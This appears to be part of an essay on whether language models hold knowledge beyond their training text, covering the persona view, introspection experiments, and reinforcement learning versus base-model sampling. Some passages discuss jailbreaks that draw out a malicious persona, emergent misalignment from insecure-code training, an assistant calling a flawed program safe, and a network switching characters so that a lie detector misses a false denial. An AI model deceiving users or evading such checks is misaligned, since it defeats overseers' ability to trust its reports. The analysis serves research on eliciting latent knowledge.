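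The meaning of a successful prediction also depends on the kind of result predicted. Smolin and Wilder used a collection of social-science experiments from Ashokkumar and colleagues. Each case described what participants saw under two conditions, and the model had to judge which condition had the higher average outcome. Nobody knows the result of a new experiment before it is run, so an accurate forecast of one would be something no writer knew. But the outcome is an average of people's responses, which a simulator of people should be unusually good at predicting. It could simulate many participants in each condition and average their responses.

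Smolin and Wilder studied whether a model's answers agreed with one another, rather than how often its forecasts were right. A model could be perfectly consistent about an experiment and still predict the wrong result. The tasks also required models to follow detailed instructions, which suggests that the models were post-trained.

A correct forecast of an unpublished experiment on mouse nerve cells would be harder for the simulator view to explain, because a model could not predict how the cells respond by imagining human participants. A base model that forecast such results better than neuroscientists could still have done it by pooling patterns from thousands of papers. To test whether it had combined particular findings, researchers could train another model without one relevant group of papers and see whether the forecast changed. They could also look for the intermediate conclusion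 in the first model's activations and alter it. If the forecast then changed as the science implies, that would be strong evidence that next-token prediction had led the network to a fact that the writers of its training text had not reached.

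## What post-training adds: a consistent speaker, new knowledge, or neither

The author who argued that a base model only simulates writers allowed that reinforcement learning might give a model knowledge of its own. This could happen in two ways, either of which could occur without the other. Training might turn many simulated speakers into a single agent that the knowledge would belong to, or it might teach the network things that its training text didn't contain.

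### Whether a trained agent has one set of beliefs

In the 2023 discussion, a member of the DeepMind team said they had hoped to run contrast-consistent search on models trained by reinforcement learning and watch coherent beliefs develop as a model became more like an agent. Problems with the method stopped them before they could do this. The team member still expected to find simulated knowledge in agents, because an agent that negotiates a price, for instance, has to represent what the seller believes.

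The commenter doubted that there would be a single agent that can also simulate people. They pictured a wide range of simulated people, within which reinforcement learning has amplified and altered a narrower range of agents. Those agents might fall mostly into two groups, helpful, honest assistants and their exact opposites, and a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's training) could bring out the second group. An investigator would then have to worry about every character the model might speak as, including those that appear only in rare circumstances.

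This greatly narrows the commenter's exception for reinforcement learning. If latent knowledge must belong to a single agent, and post-training doesn't produce one, then post-trained models have no latent knowledge either. But suppose a coding assistant's network represents a security flaw in a program and the assistant calls the program safe. People would want to know about the flaw regardless of how many characters the network can play. This suggests that the requirement that latent knowledge belong to a single agent is too strict.

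### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic similarly propose that a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character chatbot users mostly interact with. Like earlier proponents of the simulator view, they attribute beliefs and goals more readily to the character than to the network.

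Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from the surprising effects of narrow training. A model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the speaker lived in the nineteenth century. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for such code. They explain both results by asking what sort of person would write the training examples. Someone who writes insecure code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who was asked for it may just be following instructions.

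Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model's activations usually also work on its post-trained version, so the two models seem to share most of their features. Researchers have also found a direction in activation space that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

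They leave open whether anything besides the Assistant directs a chatbot's behaviour, and describe a range of possibilities.

| View | What might direct the behaviour besides the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing, because the network only runs the simulation |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks |
| Actor | Another human-like character who is playing the Assistant |
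| Narrative | The plot of a story in which the Assistant appears |
| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | The network itself, which may have aims unlike any person's |

These views are mainly about aims, but one of their examples shows how a network could have knowledge that the character it is playing lacks. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the results, so a lie detector wouldn't flag his denial. The network can still supply the results when it plays Alice, and a good method for eliciting latent knowledge should be able to recover them.

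An experiment with coin flips suggests that post-training affects more than what a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

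A pure predictor of text should not assign a fair coin better than even odds of landing in the Assistant's favour. The network's bias toward the Assistant may mean that it acquired preferences of its own, that it learned to predict stories that go the Assistant's way, or that the Assistant's traits spread to the other speakers. Marks and colleagues don't think the result decides between these explanations, but it shows that post-training can give a model a bias that persists when someone else is speaking. Researchers could look for beliefs that persist in the same way, though the role-play study of historical characters found that ordinary fine-tuning barely changed what a model represents as true.

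### Reports about the model's own activations

A model can learn from its training text how people describe their thoughts, but not what is happening in its own activations at a given moment. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey used concept injection to test whether models can report this. To obtain a vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for prompts about other words. He then added this vector to the activations while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought.

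A response counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injection and then correctly identified the concept. It had to report the injection before writing the concept word, because it could otherwise have inferred the concept from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement can't explain the result.

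The base models did much worse. They often claimed to detect a thought when there was none, and none had a success rate higher than its false-alarm rate. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to eliciting strong introspective awareness.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found the same difference in open models. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one. They also tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of its training. After the stage in which it imitated example dialogues, its detection rate was 11.5 percentage points lower than its false-alarm rate. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, its detection rate was 9.8 points higher than its false-alarm rate, which was near zero.

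Applying DPO directly to the base model also worked, with a difference of 8.4 points. Training it to imitate only the preferred replies did not work, so the comparison between good and bad replies seems to matter. The subject of the replies mattered much less, since training on any one subject gave the model at least some ability to detect injections.

Macar and colleagues traced the ability to two groups of features in the post-trained Gemma. The first group responds to disturbances in the activations soon after the injection and suppresses the second, which would otherwise make the model answer "No". They report that base models lack this circuit. Base models therefore can't be failing only because they have no speaker to whom the question applies.

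Post-training also hides some of the ability. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They think that models learn to deny having thoughts and that this also suppresses correct reports.

These models seem to have some knowledge that no writer could have given them, but it is limited. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that when a vector representing a concept is injected into large open models, they can detect that something unusual has happened even when they can't reliably identify the concept. Injected vectors are artificial, so detecting them doesn't show that a model knows whether it can answer a chemistry question.

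It is also unclear whether this knowledge belongs to the Assistant. In Gemma, detection was strongest in the usual chat format. When the researchers put the question to the "user" instead, detection was weaker but still produced no false alarms. The model began to give false alarms when they framed the exchange as a story or a dialogue between named characters. The information is therefore available to more than one speaker, but how reliably the model reports it depends on who is speaking.

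### A proof that no writer had found

The clearest case of a post-trained system going beyond its sources is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers the next day.

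Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude began by predicting human text, but it helped to establish something no human knew, and no writer in its training text had a proof it could imitate.

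It is harder to determine how much of that ability came from pretraining. Claude's post-training added objectives that don't depend on what people write. A proof-checker can reject an argument that every mathematician would accept. So at least in mathematics and programming, a checker gives a model the access to objective facts that the commenter thought a base model lacked. The dispute is whether training with this kind of feedback creates new abilities or mostly makes existing ones easier to use.

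### Giving the base model more attempts

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. To measure the effect, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

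$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

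For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Training raises the chance to 80% on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the expected share of problems solved rises from 2% to 56%. If the model gets 256 attempts per problem and one success is enough, the share falls from about 99% to 70%.

Lucky guesses don't explain most of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that a base model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely solutions, although they tested this on only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models'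 reasoning. In contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter base model. Reinforcement learning corrected the model's answers to 29 problems, all of which the base model could solve within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from putting answers in the required format. Longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

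### Getting better reasoning without training

Having 256 attempts is of little use without a way to recognise the correct one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, therefore asked whether a base model's own probabilities could identify good solutions. They drew whole texts $x$ from the distribution

$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha,$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the base model gives the text and $\alpha$ is 4 in their main experiments. Raising probabilities to a power makes likely texts more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

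This differs from lowering the temperature, which applies the same operation to one token at a time. Suppose a solution starts with algebra with probability 0.4 and with a diagram with probability 0.6. The algebra start leads to one solution, while the diagram start leads to three, each with an overall probability of 0.2. With $\alpha=2$, lowering the temperature weights the starts by 0.4² and 0.6², which favours the diagram. Karan and Du's method squares the probability of each full solution instead, so algebra gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the diagram gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which favours algebra.

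Nobody can calculate the probabilities of all possible texts, so the method works by revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then goes back to a random earlier point and writes a new continuation. The method always keeps the new version if it is more probable under the sharpened distribution, and otherwise keeps it only some of the time. After ten revisions, the model writes the next block. This generates almost nine times as many tokens as writing a solution once. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that specialises in mathematics.

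| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, without changing the model or using a checker. Lowering the temperature alone gave most of the improvement, as it did for the chess models that played better than their sources. The general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics and programming. Karan and Du also list a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, as a base model, but the "instruct" in its name indicates that it had already been post-trained.

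This is strong evidence that ordinary sampling understates what a base model can do, but it doesn't show that likely texts are true. In the mirror example, raising 0.7 and 0.3 to the fourth power and rescaling gives "seven" a probability of 97%. The method amplifies whatever was already most likely under the model, which helps in mathematics because valid arguments tend to be more likely than any particular mistake.

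### Signs that training adds new abilities

There is a simple reason why reinforcement learning might be limited to what a base model can already do. In a common version of the algorithm, the strength of the training signal for attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation over all attempts at the problem, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its signal is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

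*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a way to train a model on programming tasks it had never solved. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, so that failed attempts could earn different rewards. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and eventually rose to nearly 100%. This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, because the starting model could not have matched this result with any reasonable number of extra attempts.

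Training may also have added some abilities that didn't show up in Yue and colleagues' totals. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that ordinary training made some solvable that the base model had failed 256 times. But more became unsolvable, so the total still fell. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, the total rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

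In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, the new reasoning may have come from the teacher, and at least three of the five starting models were already post-trained.

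Studies of activations also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 reasoning-related features that were absent early in reinforcement learning but present at the end, and others that training had only amplified. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training improved answers by changing the output distribution, without changing how the model represents arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since a model might learn new ways of reasoning while still representing errors as it did before.

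The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the results depend on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. Training mostly makes success more reliable on tasks where the base model often succeeds, but it may produce something new on tasks near the limit of the model's competence.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A base model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a strict sense it can already produce any solution. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each step right 98% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 600 million attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99.9%, it will succeed 37% of the time. The model may not have learned a single new kind of step, yet it can now prove something that it could not prove in practice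 before. In this way, a model could find long proofs that go beyond human knowledge even if reinforcement learning does little besides make it more reliable.

### Abilities and represented facts

A base model might be able to write a proof given enough attempts without already representing the theorem as true, just as someone can do long multiplication without already knowing the product of every pair of numbers. Pass@k and other sampling results measure what a model can work out in writing, while a search for latent knowledge looks for information already in the activations.

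A truth probe applied to the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026 couldn't have shown whether a base model contained a proof. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the probe might have detected only their informed opinion.

Post-training can instead help a model state a fact it already represents. Laubrock found that some base models represented the right answer for negated statements but didn't give it until post-training changed how they used the information.

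To find out which of these happens in reasoning, researchers could take problems that a base model usually gets wrong but solves after reinforcement learning. They would train a probe to detect the right answer on some of these problems, then test it on the others, both just after the base model reads the problem and at each step as it writes a correct solution. If the answer were present from the start, reinforcement learning would have taught the model to express a fact it already represented. If the answer appeared only after the intermediate steps, the base model would have had only a method for finding it.
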